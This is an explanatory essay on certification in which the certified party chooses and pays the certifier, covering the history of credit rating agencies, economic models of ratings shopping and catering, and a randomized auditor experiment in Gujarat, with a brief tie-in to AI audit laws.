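# When the Certified Party Picks and Pays the Certifier: Evidence from Credit Ratings, Audits and Labels, and What It Means for AI

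## Who certifies, who pays, and why it matters

A certifier judges a product, a firm or a claim against a standard and reports the result to others. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, auditors for company accounts, inspectors for factories, and verifiers for the sustainability labels on coffee or timber. Many certifiers are private businesses that compete for work, and the party being judged often picks and pays them. This arrangement is usually called issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the companies and governments that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them. Critics have long objected that a certifier that lives on its clients' fees has a reason to please them. Defenders answer that a certifier will lose its business if nobody trusts it. Several AI audit laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 allow the same arrangement, letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

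### What a certifier sells

*An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) starts from the fact that borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay. A lender who cannot tell sound borrowers from shaky ones risks attracting mostly shaky ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. A large bank can study borrowers itself, but a small investor usually has to turn to a specialist. Sound borrowers also benefit, because a credible rating separates them from weaker rivals; only the weakest would prefer that lenders knew less. Both lenders and sound borrowers therefore have a reason to pay for an accurate rating, and the service itself does not determine which of them should.

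A certifier sells a signal that is worth something only if people believe it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a rating agency's reputation as users' beliefs about its accuracy, which they revise with every new rating and every default. Darcy, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis*, calls such a business a gatekeeper, a term borrowed from the legal scholar John Coffee. A gatekeeper pledges its reputation for the accuracy of what it verifies. It also gains less from the deal than its client does, so the threat of punishment deters it more easily. An inspector who earns $2,000 from a factory has little reason to risk a business that took decades to build. This reasoning weakens if the factory's owner supplies half the inspector's income.

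### Four roles and one factory

Suppose a shirt factory wants to sell to a foreign retailer. The retailer cannot see the fire exits from its head office, so it orders only from factories with a fire-safety certificate, and three inspection firms offer one. Somebody has to write the safety standard, somebody has to choose the inspection firm, somebody has to pay it, and somebody will rely on its report. A retailer that sends its own staff with its own checklist holds all four roles. Under issuer-pays, the factory does the choosing and the paying while the retailer does the relying. The standard-setter, meaning the body that writes the requirements, may be a separate organisation again. In bond rating, choosing and paying moved from one side of the market to the other around 1970:

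| Role | Ratings sold to investors | Ratings charged to issuers | The shirt factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Rating agency | Rating agency | Standard-setter |
| Chooses the certifier | Investor | Issuer | Factory |
| Pays | Investor | Issuer | Factory |
| Relies on the report | Investors, and bank regulators from 1936 | Investors and regulators | Retailer |

The party that chooses the certifier usually pays it too, but doesn't have to. The retailer could choose the inspector and have the factory pay. In an AI audit, the developer is in the factory's position, and those who rely on the report may include governments and members of the public who never bought anything from the developer.

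When the factory chooses the inspector, it can ask all three inspection firms for a report and show the retailer only the best. This practice, called shopping, misleads the retailer even if every inspector is honest. Suppose each firm mistakenly passes one unsafe factory in five. If the retailer sees a report from one firm picked at random, an unsafe factory has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the factory can collect three reports and withhold the unfavourable ones, the chance that at least one firm passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, provided the firms err independently. With five firms, the chance is 67 per cent.

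In catering, by contrast, a certifier loosens its own judgement to win or keep a client. For example, one of the three firms lost the factory's business last year and now overlooks a blocked exit that its own manual counts as a failure. A contingent fee, which the factory pays only if it passes, would strengthen the temptation. If the other two firms then lose clients and loosen their judgement too, the result is a race to the bottom, which can continue until the retailer learns nothing from the certificate.

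Shopping and catering look alike in the reports, since both produce too many good results. In *Multiple ratings and credit standards*, Cantor and Packer (1996) tried to distinguish them. Smaller agencies tended to give companies higher ratings than the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), did. The smaller agencies may have been more lenient, or companies that expected a low third rating may not have asked for one. Using corporate ratings from the end of 1993, Cantor and Packer found that companies' choices about whether to seek a third rating could explain at most half of the average difference. Catering could explain the rest, but so could a sincere belief among the smaller agencies that the risks were lower.

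At the same 2012 event as White, the economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz argued that issuer-pays is probably necessary for ratings shopping but not sufficient, because clients also need bargaining power. An agency can more easily bear to lose a company with a handful of ratings than a client that brings thousands.

### How bond raters came to charge issuers

John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds that he sold to investors. By 1924, three other firms were selling ratings the same way. No rule required anyone to buy a manual, so White takes the firms' survival as evidence that investors found the ratings useful. In 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds below "investment grade", as judged by "recognized rating manuals", and state insurance regulators wrote ratings into their own rules over the following decades.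 Ratings now carried legal weight, but investors kept paying for them for another thirty years.

Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, a history based on the archives of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), place the switch between 1968 and 1970. It came in steps. In January 1968 S&P announced fees for rating municipal bonds, the debt of towns and other local bodies. White (2012), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, quotes the *New York Times* story of the day, in which a reporter asked the S&P vice president Brenton Harries whether such fees might create a conflict of interest. Harries said they would not. Moody's began charging municipal issuers in May 1970 and companies that October. S&P took longer over corporate bonds and went on rating them without charging the issuer until July 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter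 Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

The change looked abrupt to issuers. Arthur Mohor, finance director of the township of East Brunswick, described it to the New Jersey Tax Policy Committee around the end of 1970. S&P had sent a telegram in July saying that it now rated municipal bonds "only for a fee". East Brunswick had not requested a rating for its next issue, so S&P would treat that issue, and all the township's existing bonds, as unrated. Moody's fees for ordinary municipal bonds ranged from $600 for a place of up to 50,000 people to $1,350 for one of a million or more. The smallest fee was 0.1% of a $600,000 issue, far less than the lawyers charged. Mohor still resented the fees, mainly because towns could not refuse to pay them, since regulators used the ratings to decide which bonds banks and insurers could hold. He also told the committee that the agencies had always treated him fairly.

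White says nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched to charging issuers, but suggests two reasons. First, cheap photocopying spread in the late 1960s and threatened sales of rating manuals, at a time when the press was reporting that the agencies struggled to raise enough money from investors. Second, so many rules referred to ratings by then that issuers needed them and could be made to pay. The magazine Regulation (2002) adds the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, which frightened bond buyers and made issuers more willing to pay for proof of their soundness.

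S&P announced its first fees two years before Penn Central failed, so the bankruptcy cannot have started the change, though it may have made it easier to extend fees to companies. The bank rules were over thirty years old by then, so they explain why East Brunswick had to pay but not why S&P began charging when it did. Photocopying fits the timing best, but the evidence that it caused the change is circumstantial.

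The new income paid for much more analysis. In 1967 and 1968 city officials had complained to Congress that the agencies rated them with too few staff and computers. Smith and Wright cite the historian Richard Sylla, who counted a handful of analysts before the switch and, by 1995, some 800 at S&P and 560 at Moody's. Regulators also relied more on ratings after the switch. In 1975 the SEC told securities firms to use ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to calculate how much capital they needed. Some of its own staff had argued for using market prices instead. They had reason to be wary of ratings, because the unit that rated Penn Central's short-term debt had kept it at "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy. An earlier draft of the rule required a rating from one agency, but the final version required ratings from two. Smith and Wright suspect the SEC made this change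 to guard against inflated ratings.

### Why it is hard to make readers pay

A free rider benefits from something that other people have paid for. Suppose that inspecting the shirt factory costs $3,000 and that the report is worth $200 to each of fifty retailers. Their combined benefit is $10,000, so the inspection is worth doing. But once one retailer has the report, copying it costs almost nothing, so each retailer does best to wait for another to buy it. The inspector sells a few copies and loses money. It could restrict the report to subscribers, but then some retailers that would have used it to avoid a dangerous supplier won't see it, and copies leak anyway. The factory can't free-ride, because it gets no certificate unless it pays, and it has a reason to pay because it profits from the trust of all fifty retailers.

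According to Financial History (2015), investors who had not bought the rating manuals got the ratings from investors who had. In Senate testimony after the 2008 financial crisis, White mentioned three smaller US agencies that still charged investors. By 2013, White could name only one, Egan-Jones, among the ten agencies that the SEC recognised. Two other firms, Kroll and Morningstar, had bought investor-paid agencies in 2010 and were moving them towards issuer fees. These are too few firms to show that free-riding alone caused the decline of the investor-paid model, especially as SEC recognition had long been hard for newcomers to obtain.

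People who rely on a rating or certificate do not always want it to be accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points out that when rules refer to ratings, investors gain from generous ones, because a bank or insurer can then hold less capital against the same bond. A retailer that wants cheap shirts and a certificate for its files has much the same interest in leniency. Public funding would also avoid free-riding, and Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, proposes a publicly funded rating body to work alongside the private ones.

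### The hope and the worry

People favour competing private certifiers because specialists often know more than a government office can, and because private firms can hire quickly and revise their methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition also prevents one certifier's mistake or grudge from deciding the outcome for everyone it judges. White wants more rating agencies for similar reasons. He expects them to bring new methods and perhaps new ways of charging, and he blames the SEC for keeping entrants out. At the end of 2000, the SEC recognised only three agencies. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends the issuer-pays model itself, concluding that it gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings would.

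The worry is that certifiers will compete for the approval of the parties they certify instead of the people who rely on their judgments. White's case for competition depends on investors choosing whose advice to trust, but when issuers pay, the agencies must first win over the issuers, who, as Lynch notes, will always seek the highest rating they can get. Abrantes-Metz accepted that more agencies would make ratings cheaper but saw no reason to expect better ones, since each new agency raises the odds that at least one will give a bad bond the top grade. Still, the conflict of interest caused little trouble for thirty years. White credits the agencies' concern for their reputations, the thousands of issuers, none of whom provided much of an agency's income, and the simplicity of the bonds, which let outside analysts spot a bad rating. All three safeguards were weaker in the market for mortgage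 securities before 2008.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments like these cannot settle how often certifiers give in to the parties that pay them. Economic models show what a self-interested certifier would do under stated assumptions, and so which conditions matter, but not how common those conditions are. An experiment can randomly assign some firms to a new arrangement and leave others under the old one, so that a difference between the groups has one likely cause, but it covers only one trade in one place. Statistical studies cover far more cases but must rule out rival explanations. Jiang and colleagues did this by comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged companies. After S&P began charging them too, in July 1974, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general rise in ratings would not explain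 this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

When rules change, researchers can compare the same certifiers before and after, but legislatures that act after a scandal usually change several things at once. The most convincing studies, whatever their design, include a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of something a certifier has already judged. Without one, a high pass rate could mean either that inspectors are lenient or that factories are safe.

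Case reports of failures can show what certifiers knew and when, in more detail than any data set. But inquiries follow certificates that turned out to be wrong, so the reports are a poor guide to how often certifiers fail. They can also make incompetence look like bias. Lucas argues that S&P kept its ratings of mortgage securities far too high even after mid-2007, when almost no new ones were being issued and there were hardly any fees left to win. The natural comparison is with certifiers that kept their standards even though their clients paid them. If these certifiers share something that the failed ones lacked, it may matter more than who paid.

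## What economic models predict

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled issuers shopping among rating agencies that always report what they believe. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of such models, that issuers of complex bonds gain more from shopping because honest opinions differ more about complex bonds than about simple ones.

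### The arithmetic of shopping

Suppose several inspectors each score the shirt factory for fire safety. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of scores fall within s of the truth. If the owner collects two scores and shows the retailer the higher one, that score exceeds the truth by 0.56s on average. The highest of three exceeds it by 0.85s, and the highest of five by 1.16s. For credit ratings, if s is half a grade on a simple bond, the highest of three ratings is about 0.4 of a grade too high on average. If s is two grades on a complicated mortgage security, it is about 1.7 grades too high.

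The same applies to pass-or-fail certificates, even when inspectors are careful. If each inspector wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad products, a seller who takes a bad product to four of them has an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one pass.

These figures assume that certifiers err independently. In practice they may share data, methods and blind spots. If the errors of any two certifiers have a correlation of r, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). The last column of the table gives the typical error if the owner has to show every score and the retailer averages them:

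| Scores collected | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.5 | Best score, correlation 0.9 | Typical error if all scores are shown (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00s |
| 2 | 0.56s too high | 0.40s too high | 0.18s too high | 0.71s |
| 3 | 0.85s too high | 0.60s too high | 0.27s too high | 0.58s |
| 5 | 1.16s too high | 0.82s too high | 0.37s too high | 0.45s |

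Correlation between inspectors' errors has a similar effect on passes and failures. If half of each inspector's wrong passes come from a defect that all four inspectors miss, the seller's chance of getting at least one pass falls from 18.5 to about 12 per cent. If the four always err together, it falls to 5 per cent. But correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful, because the second inspector seldom catches the first one's mistakes.

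Disclosure removes the inflation without that drawback. Suppose the inspectors pass 95 per cent of good products and 5 per cent of bad ones. A pass is 19 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one if the seller asked only one inspector, but only 5.4 times as likely if the seller could have tried four and hidden the failures. With disclosure, the retailer sees every result, and a record of one pass and three failures is 361 times as likely for a bad product as for a good one.

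A retailer can therefore correct for shopping only if it knows how many inspectors the seller tried, and even then it loses the information in the hidden reports. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2016) studies the case where investors cannot see which agencies an issuer has approached. Bond issuers could easily keep such approaches quiet. John Coffee told Congress in 2008, in testimony quoted by Jeon and Lovo, that an agency charged one fee for advising a client and indicating the likely rating, and another for delivering the rating. A client who disliked the indication could leave before paying the second fee.

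Certifiers could refuse to let clients hide results. Jeon and Lovo cite a model by Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2009) in which agencies find it worthwhile to let clients hide results only if the agencies face competition. Competition thus gives clients more opinions to choose from and gives certifiers a reason to keep the rejected ones private.

### The reputation inequality

Catering involves a deliberate choice by the certifier. A certifier that cares only about profit stays strict if

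chance of exposure × future profit lost ≥ gain from leniency.

Imagine that a single firm inspects every factory in a region and earns a profit of $400,000 a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that income is worth $4 million today, and a scandal would destroy all of it. The owner of several factories offers the firm extra work worth $150,000 in profit if it passes an unsafe building. The chance of exposure is 5 per cent, so the firm expects to lose $200,000 by accepting, and it refuses. If rivals then enter the market and reduce the firm's profit to $200,000 a year, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the firm accepts.

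This answer depends on two further assumptions: that the offer stays the same after the rivals arrive, and that a scandal costs the firm all its business whether or not it has rivals. The table varies both:

| Situation | Annual profit | Share lost in a scandal | Expected loss | Gain from leniency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole inspector | $400,000 | All | $200,000 | $150,000 | Strict |
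| Rivals enter, same offer | $200,000 | All | $100,000 | $150,000 | Lenient |
| Rivals enter, offer also halves | $200,000 | All | $100,000 | $75,000 | Strict |
| Sole inspector that retailers cannot replace | $400,000 | A quarter | $50,000 | $150,000 | Lenient |
| Rivals enter, retailers can now leave | $320,000 | All | $160,000 | $150,000 | Strict |

*Reputation and Competition for Information Intermediaries* (Lo, 2010) gives a reason to expect the second row. In her model, agencies know exactly which products are good, and buyers find out after trying one, so an agency that lies loses its reputation at once. Two agencies compete for the sellers of good products by cutting their fees, which lowers the future profit from staying honest. Sellers of bad products still have to pay as much as a false rating is worth to them, because an agency offered less would rather protect its reputation.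 Competition therefore reduces the value of a good reputation but not the gain from cheating, so two agencies lie more often than one would.

The last two rows follow a different line of reasoning, which Lo attributes to Hörner (2002). In Hörner's model, producers decide how much effort to put into quality, and competition makes them more careful because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. The same could hold for certifiers. The profit a certifier has at risk is the difference between what it earns with a good reputation and what it earns with a bad one, and that difference is small for a monopolist whose certificates everyone still needs after a scandal.

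### Trusting investors and a second agency

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines shopping and catering in one model. A bond is equally likely to be good or bad. Good bonds never default, and bad ones default with probability p. The agency's private analysis is correct with probability e. The agency posts a fee, analyzes the bond and shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad rating, the agency earns nothing from one, so its fee is in effect contingent on a good rating.

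Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. Others are trusting and take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. If a bond with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency's own analysis was unfavourable. If it was, they ignore its ratings from then on, and the agency loses future business worth R.

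Suppose a rating agency concludes that a bond is bad. Its conclusion is right with probability e, and a bad bond defaults with probability p, so the chance that the bond is bad and defaults is e × p. If the agency loses R when investors catch it lying, it inflates the rating if its fee exceeds e × p × R. With e = 0.9, p = 0.3 and R = $1 million, that threshold is $270,000. This assumes that investors can always recognise a lie after a default, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme. If investors could do so only half the time, the threshold would fall to $135,000.

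Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an agency that rates everything as good, so the fee it can charge depends on trusting investors, who will pay more for a bond because of its rating. Ratings inflation therefore becomes more likely as the share of trusting investors grows. It is also more likely when defaults are rare, because an inflated rating is then less likely to be exposed. Both conditions tend to hold in a boom. Large clients strengthen the incentive to inflate ratings, and Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which twelve firms arranged 80 per cent of subprime mortgage deals.

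Their main result is that one truthful agency produces more value for issuers and investors together than two truthful agencies do. If each agency is 90 per cent accurate, a bad bond has a 10 per cent chance of a favourable opinion from one agency and a 19 per cent chance of at least one from two. An issuer with mixed opinions hides the unfavourable one and can set a price that only trusting investors will pay. The trusting investors buy too much, while sophisticated investors, who would have bought some of the bond at a fair price, stay out. The issuer thus withholds the second opinion just when it would be most useful for correcting the first. The result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, and shopping would not occur if everyone were sophisticated.

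Adding a second agency would help if it made ratings honest, because two truthful agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings. In the model, this can happen only when few investors are trusting and a second favourable rating adds little to the first. Whether it does also depends on how much future business each agency has to lose, which Bolton and colleagues first treat as fixed.

When they instead derive that loss from second-period profits, competition reduces the gain from lying and the future profit at stake in the same proportion, as in the third row of the inspector table. The number of agencies then has no effect on their honesty. Competition's only remaining effect is the harm from shopping, so the single agency always does better. The gain from lying falls here because an issuer can buy both ratings, and each agency can charge only for what its rating adds to the other's.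 It doesn't fall in Lo's model, where the seller chooses one agency. This difference in how clients buy opinions explains much of why the models disagree about whether competition makes certifiers less honest.

Bolton and colleagues also extend the model to issuers that can redesign a bond after a bad rating. The issuer splits it into a senior part, which has first claim on repayments, and a junior part, which absorbs the first losses. It makes the senior part just safe enough to earn a good rating, sells it and keeps the rest. Here they assume that the agencies are truthful and make no mistakes, but investors still overpay because they treat a bond that barely qualifies as though it were as safe as any other with the same rating. Even an accurate rating can therefore mislead buyers if sellers design products to just pass and buyers ignore how narrowly they passed.

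In the model, requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would remove the agencies' reason to inflate and stop issuers from shopping for ratings. Charging for the analysis in advance also removes the reason to inflate, but it stops shopping only if the agency must publish the result. However, an agency paid in advance may do no real analysis, because it gets the same fee for careless work. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want outside oversight of rating methods.

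### How a certifier can spend its reputation

A certifier's temptation to exploit its reputation may change as it builds that reputation over time. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) ask whether concern for reputation is enough to discipline a single agency. As Jeon and Lovo describe the model, investors do not know whether the agency is committed to telling the truth or does so only when it is profitable. The more they trust the agency, the more it can charge for a good rating. A project with a bad rating does not go ahead, and the agency earns no fee from it.

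An opportunistic agency is fairly honest at first. Its ratings don't yet sell for much, so a false one would earn little, and turning down a bad project improves its reputation. Once investors trust the agency, it can charge full price for a false rating and has little reputation left to gain by being honest. Mathis and colleagues find that if rating complex products is a major source of income, the agency inflates its ratings every time once its reputation is good enough.

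Lo restates the condition in a simple form. Let w be the fee that an agency with a perfect reputation can charge, λ the share of products that are good, and δ the value today of a dollar from the next deal. An agency that lies now earns w and then nothing. If it refuses, it earns nothing now but can charge w on the next deal, and it keeps its reputation if that product is good. If it plans to lie about the next bad product, refusing now is worth δw/(1 − λδ). Lying now is worth more if that amount is less than w, or equivalently if δ(1 + λ) is less than 1.

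Suppose half of all products are good. If deals arrive once a year and the agency discounts at 10 per cent a year, δ is 0.91 and waiting is worth 1.67w, so the agency has good reason to protect its reputation. If deals arrive once every five years, δ is 0.62 and waiting is worth only 0.90w, so the agency lies even though it is certain to be exposed. A certifier therefore has more reason to be honest when it has a steady flow of modest jobs than when it has a few large ones.

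Income from other work can make an agency honest again. If the second agency also rates simple bonds, and a scandal would cost it profits from that business worth 0.2w today, refusing to lie is worth 1.10w and the agency stays strict. Mathis and colleagues conclude more generally that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. This protection disappears if clients for simple bonds don't care about a scandal in the agency's other ratings.

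### Ratings that are valuable even when they are wrong

In the models so far, a rating is worth buying only if someone believes it. But regulators also rely on ratings, and Jeon and Lovo describe legal scholar Frank Partnoy's (1999) view that agencies therefore sell "regulatory licenses". On this view, an agency with official recognition could keep selling them after losing its reputation. Since one agency's licence is as good as another's, the view predicts a race to the bottom.

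*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency whose ratings both inform investors and are used in financial regulation. Investors are rational and are not fooled by the ratings. The agency decides how much to spend on analysis and how strict to be.

Suppose a rating agency has ten clients, six of them sound. Analysing all ten costs $200,000, and each sound client will pay $100,000 for a credible top grade, so careful work earns a profit of $400,000. If the agency skips the analysis and gives everyone a top grade, the grades carry no information and nobody pays for them. Now suppose a new rule makes every top-graded bond worth an extra $150,000 to the banks that buy it, and the agency can add this to its fee. Careful work now earns $1.3 million, but giving all ten clients a top grade without analysis earns $1.5 million. Skipping the analysis is more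 profitable whenever the rule's benefit exceeds $100,000 per bond.

Opp and colleagues find that a modest regulatory benefit for highly rated securities can make ratings more or less informative, but always increases the number of high ratings. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops collecting information. Educating investors would not help in that case, because they already know the ratings are uninformative and want them for the regulatory benefit.

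In the model that Cole and Cooley present in *Rating Agencies* (2014), reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay for them. Cole and Cooley acknowledge that some distortion remains because issuers need not disclose the ratings they buy, but they see regulators' reliance on ratings as a larger problem. Their argument is the most direct theoretical defence of letting issuers pay. It requires investors to draw sensible conclusions from the ratings they see, whereas the problem that Bolton and colleagues describe arises because some investors don't.

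### When sellers need a strict certifier

In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) model sellers that can choose among certifiers, when users know how strict each certifier is. A seller picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade users. A seller whose product is already attractive can use a fairly lenient one, but if users have more doubts, the seller must choose a stricter certifier or offer concessions, such as a lower price.

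Suppose a retailer gains $100 from buying a sound product and loses $300 from buying an unsound one. It will buy only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the product is sound. Every certifier passes all sound products, but some pass more unsound ones than others. If 70 per cent of products like the seller's are sound, the retailer will accept a certificate from a certifier that passes up to 78 per cent of unsound ones. If only 50 per cent are sound, the limit falls to 33 per cent, and if 20 per cent are sound, it falls to 8 per cent. Sellers whose kind of product is least often sound therefore have to use strict certifiers, and strict certifiers can stay in business by serving them.

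This kind of competition prevents a race to the bottom, but it does not lead to the strictest possible certification, because each seller chooses a certifier just strict enough to persuade the retailer. The retailer also considers only its own losses, so even when it is fully alert, the certificate can protect other people poorly. If half of the $300 loss falls on workers or neighbours, the retailer will buy when it is only 60 per cent sure that the product is sound, and the middle seller can use a certifier that passes up to 67 per cent of unsound products.

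*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who approach certifiers one after another. In Bolton and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a seller may try a demanding certifier first if a rejection will stay hidden, then move to an easier one, much as researchers submit a paper to a leading journal and, if it is rejected, to a less selective one. The final certificate is still informative because readers know that the leading journal is harder to get into, although they cannot tell whether a paper in the lesser journal was rejected elsewhere. The model leaves out the possibility that certifiers will loosen their judgement to win clients, so it is a better guide to shopping than to catering.

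Competition can also lead certifiers to reveal more. Lo describes a model by Lizzeri (1999) in which a monopoly certifier tells buyers only whether a product meets a minimum standard, while competing certifiers can end up disclosing everything they know. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers can bind themselves to a disclosure policy in advance. Lo, Bolton and colleagues, and Mathis and colleagues all assume that they can't, and that they lie when lying is profitable.

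### What separates the two outcomes

After surveying these models, Jeon and Lovo find no general answer to whether more competition among rating agencies benefits society. The outcome depends above all on whether the people who rely on certificates know which certifiers are strict, learn about opinions that sellers rejected, and bear the loss when a certificate is wrong. If all three are true, sellers have to hire strict certifiers, and certifiers can compete by being strict. If users can't tell certifiers apart, or want the certificate only to satisfy a rule, sellers will look for lenient certifiers.

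A certifier's incentive to cheat also depends on how much more it earns from a favourable result than from an unfavourable one. If it earns the same from both, it has no immediate reason to cheat, but it may still do so to keep a client. In Frenkel's (2011) model, as summarised by Jeon and Lovo, clients know more about their own quality than the public does, so they can spot a lenient certifier early. The certifier can then build a reputation for leniency among clients while its public reputation remains good. This reputation among clients is more valuable when the same clients keep coming back.

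Exposure also has to depend on whether the certifier was honest and careful. In a model by Mariano (2012), an agency that wants to look well informed but doubts its own analysis tends to issue the rating that everyone already expects. It may suppress a warning to protect its reputation, even without pressure from the client. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* explains that caring about reputation is different from caring about whether ratings are reliable.

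If a new certifier rejects a bond and the project never goes ahead, nobody learns whether the rejection was right. Jeon and Lovo show in a model that an entrant with limited time to prove itself cannot credibly promise to be truthful, because rejections would leave it without a track record. An entrant could avoid this problem if somebody also tested rejected products, or if products went on sale regardless of the result.

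The models also imply that the same agency may be strict with ordinary corporate bonds and lenient with mortgage securities, where the safeguards that White listed were weaker. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) review the statistical studies in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* and report much stronger evidence of catering in complex securities than in corporate bonds.

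## Experiments that changed who picks and pays the auditor

In 2009, four economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year experiment in which about half of a group of factories stopped choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. The researchers sent technicians to re-measure pollution at the same plants so they could tell how often the auditors' reports were false. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the results.

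### Gujarat's audit market

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, after government inspections had failed to keep pollution within legal limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

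The court added several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because in the year before the study the board had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one plant in ten.

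Prices suggest that many auditors were not doing proper audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A plant that only wants a passing report has no reason to pay for real readings, so competition pushed the price below the cost of taking them. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

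### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group.

The research team chose each treatment plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full set of measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges carried out unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

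To score an auditor, the team subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the result by the standard deviation of that pollutant's back-check readings, and averaged the scores across pollutants. If the auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant was −1. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor who regularly reports too little will end up with a low score. Such an auditor is also unlikely to avoid back-checks for long. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 11 per cent chance that none of them is checked.

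Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some control plants, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took 2,953 pollution samples at 408 plants across both groups.

### How often the auditors misreported

One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small particles and droplets that damages the lungs and heart. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At control plants, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks did. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent were.

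The back-checks rule out two innocent explanations for the cluster just below the limit. If plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

| | Control plants: auditors | Control plants: back-checks | Treatment plants: auditors | Treatment plants: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
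| Particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance made up about 29 per cent of readings at control plants and about 5 per cent at treatment plants, or roughly 80 per cent less. Some misreporting continued under the new system, as the remaining cluster of particulate readings shows.

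A better mix of auditors cannot explain the improvement, even if more honest ones were keener to join the new system. Nine audit firms worked for both groups in the first year and 15 did in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms. When the comparison also subtracts the back-check readings, the same-firm difference is in the same direction, but it is based on far fewer readings and is not statistically significant.

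The same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them and who checked their work, which is strong evidence of catering to clients. Gujarat therefore did not have to find new, honest auditors, and more of the existing ones volunteered for the new system than it could use.

### What happened to pollution

Average pollution at plants in the treatment group fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to control plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. A fall that large is possible because the average plant that discharged without further treatment was at more than six times the limit.

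The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. A plant at up to 1.5 times the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for a plant at over ten times the limit. More accurate audits thus seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

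The estimated fall depends partly on several control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

They estimate that the reform cost plants, auditors and the regulator about $1,300 per treatment plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the value of cleaner air and water is uncertain and their estimate of plants' spending on pollution reduction covers only equipment, not running costs.

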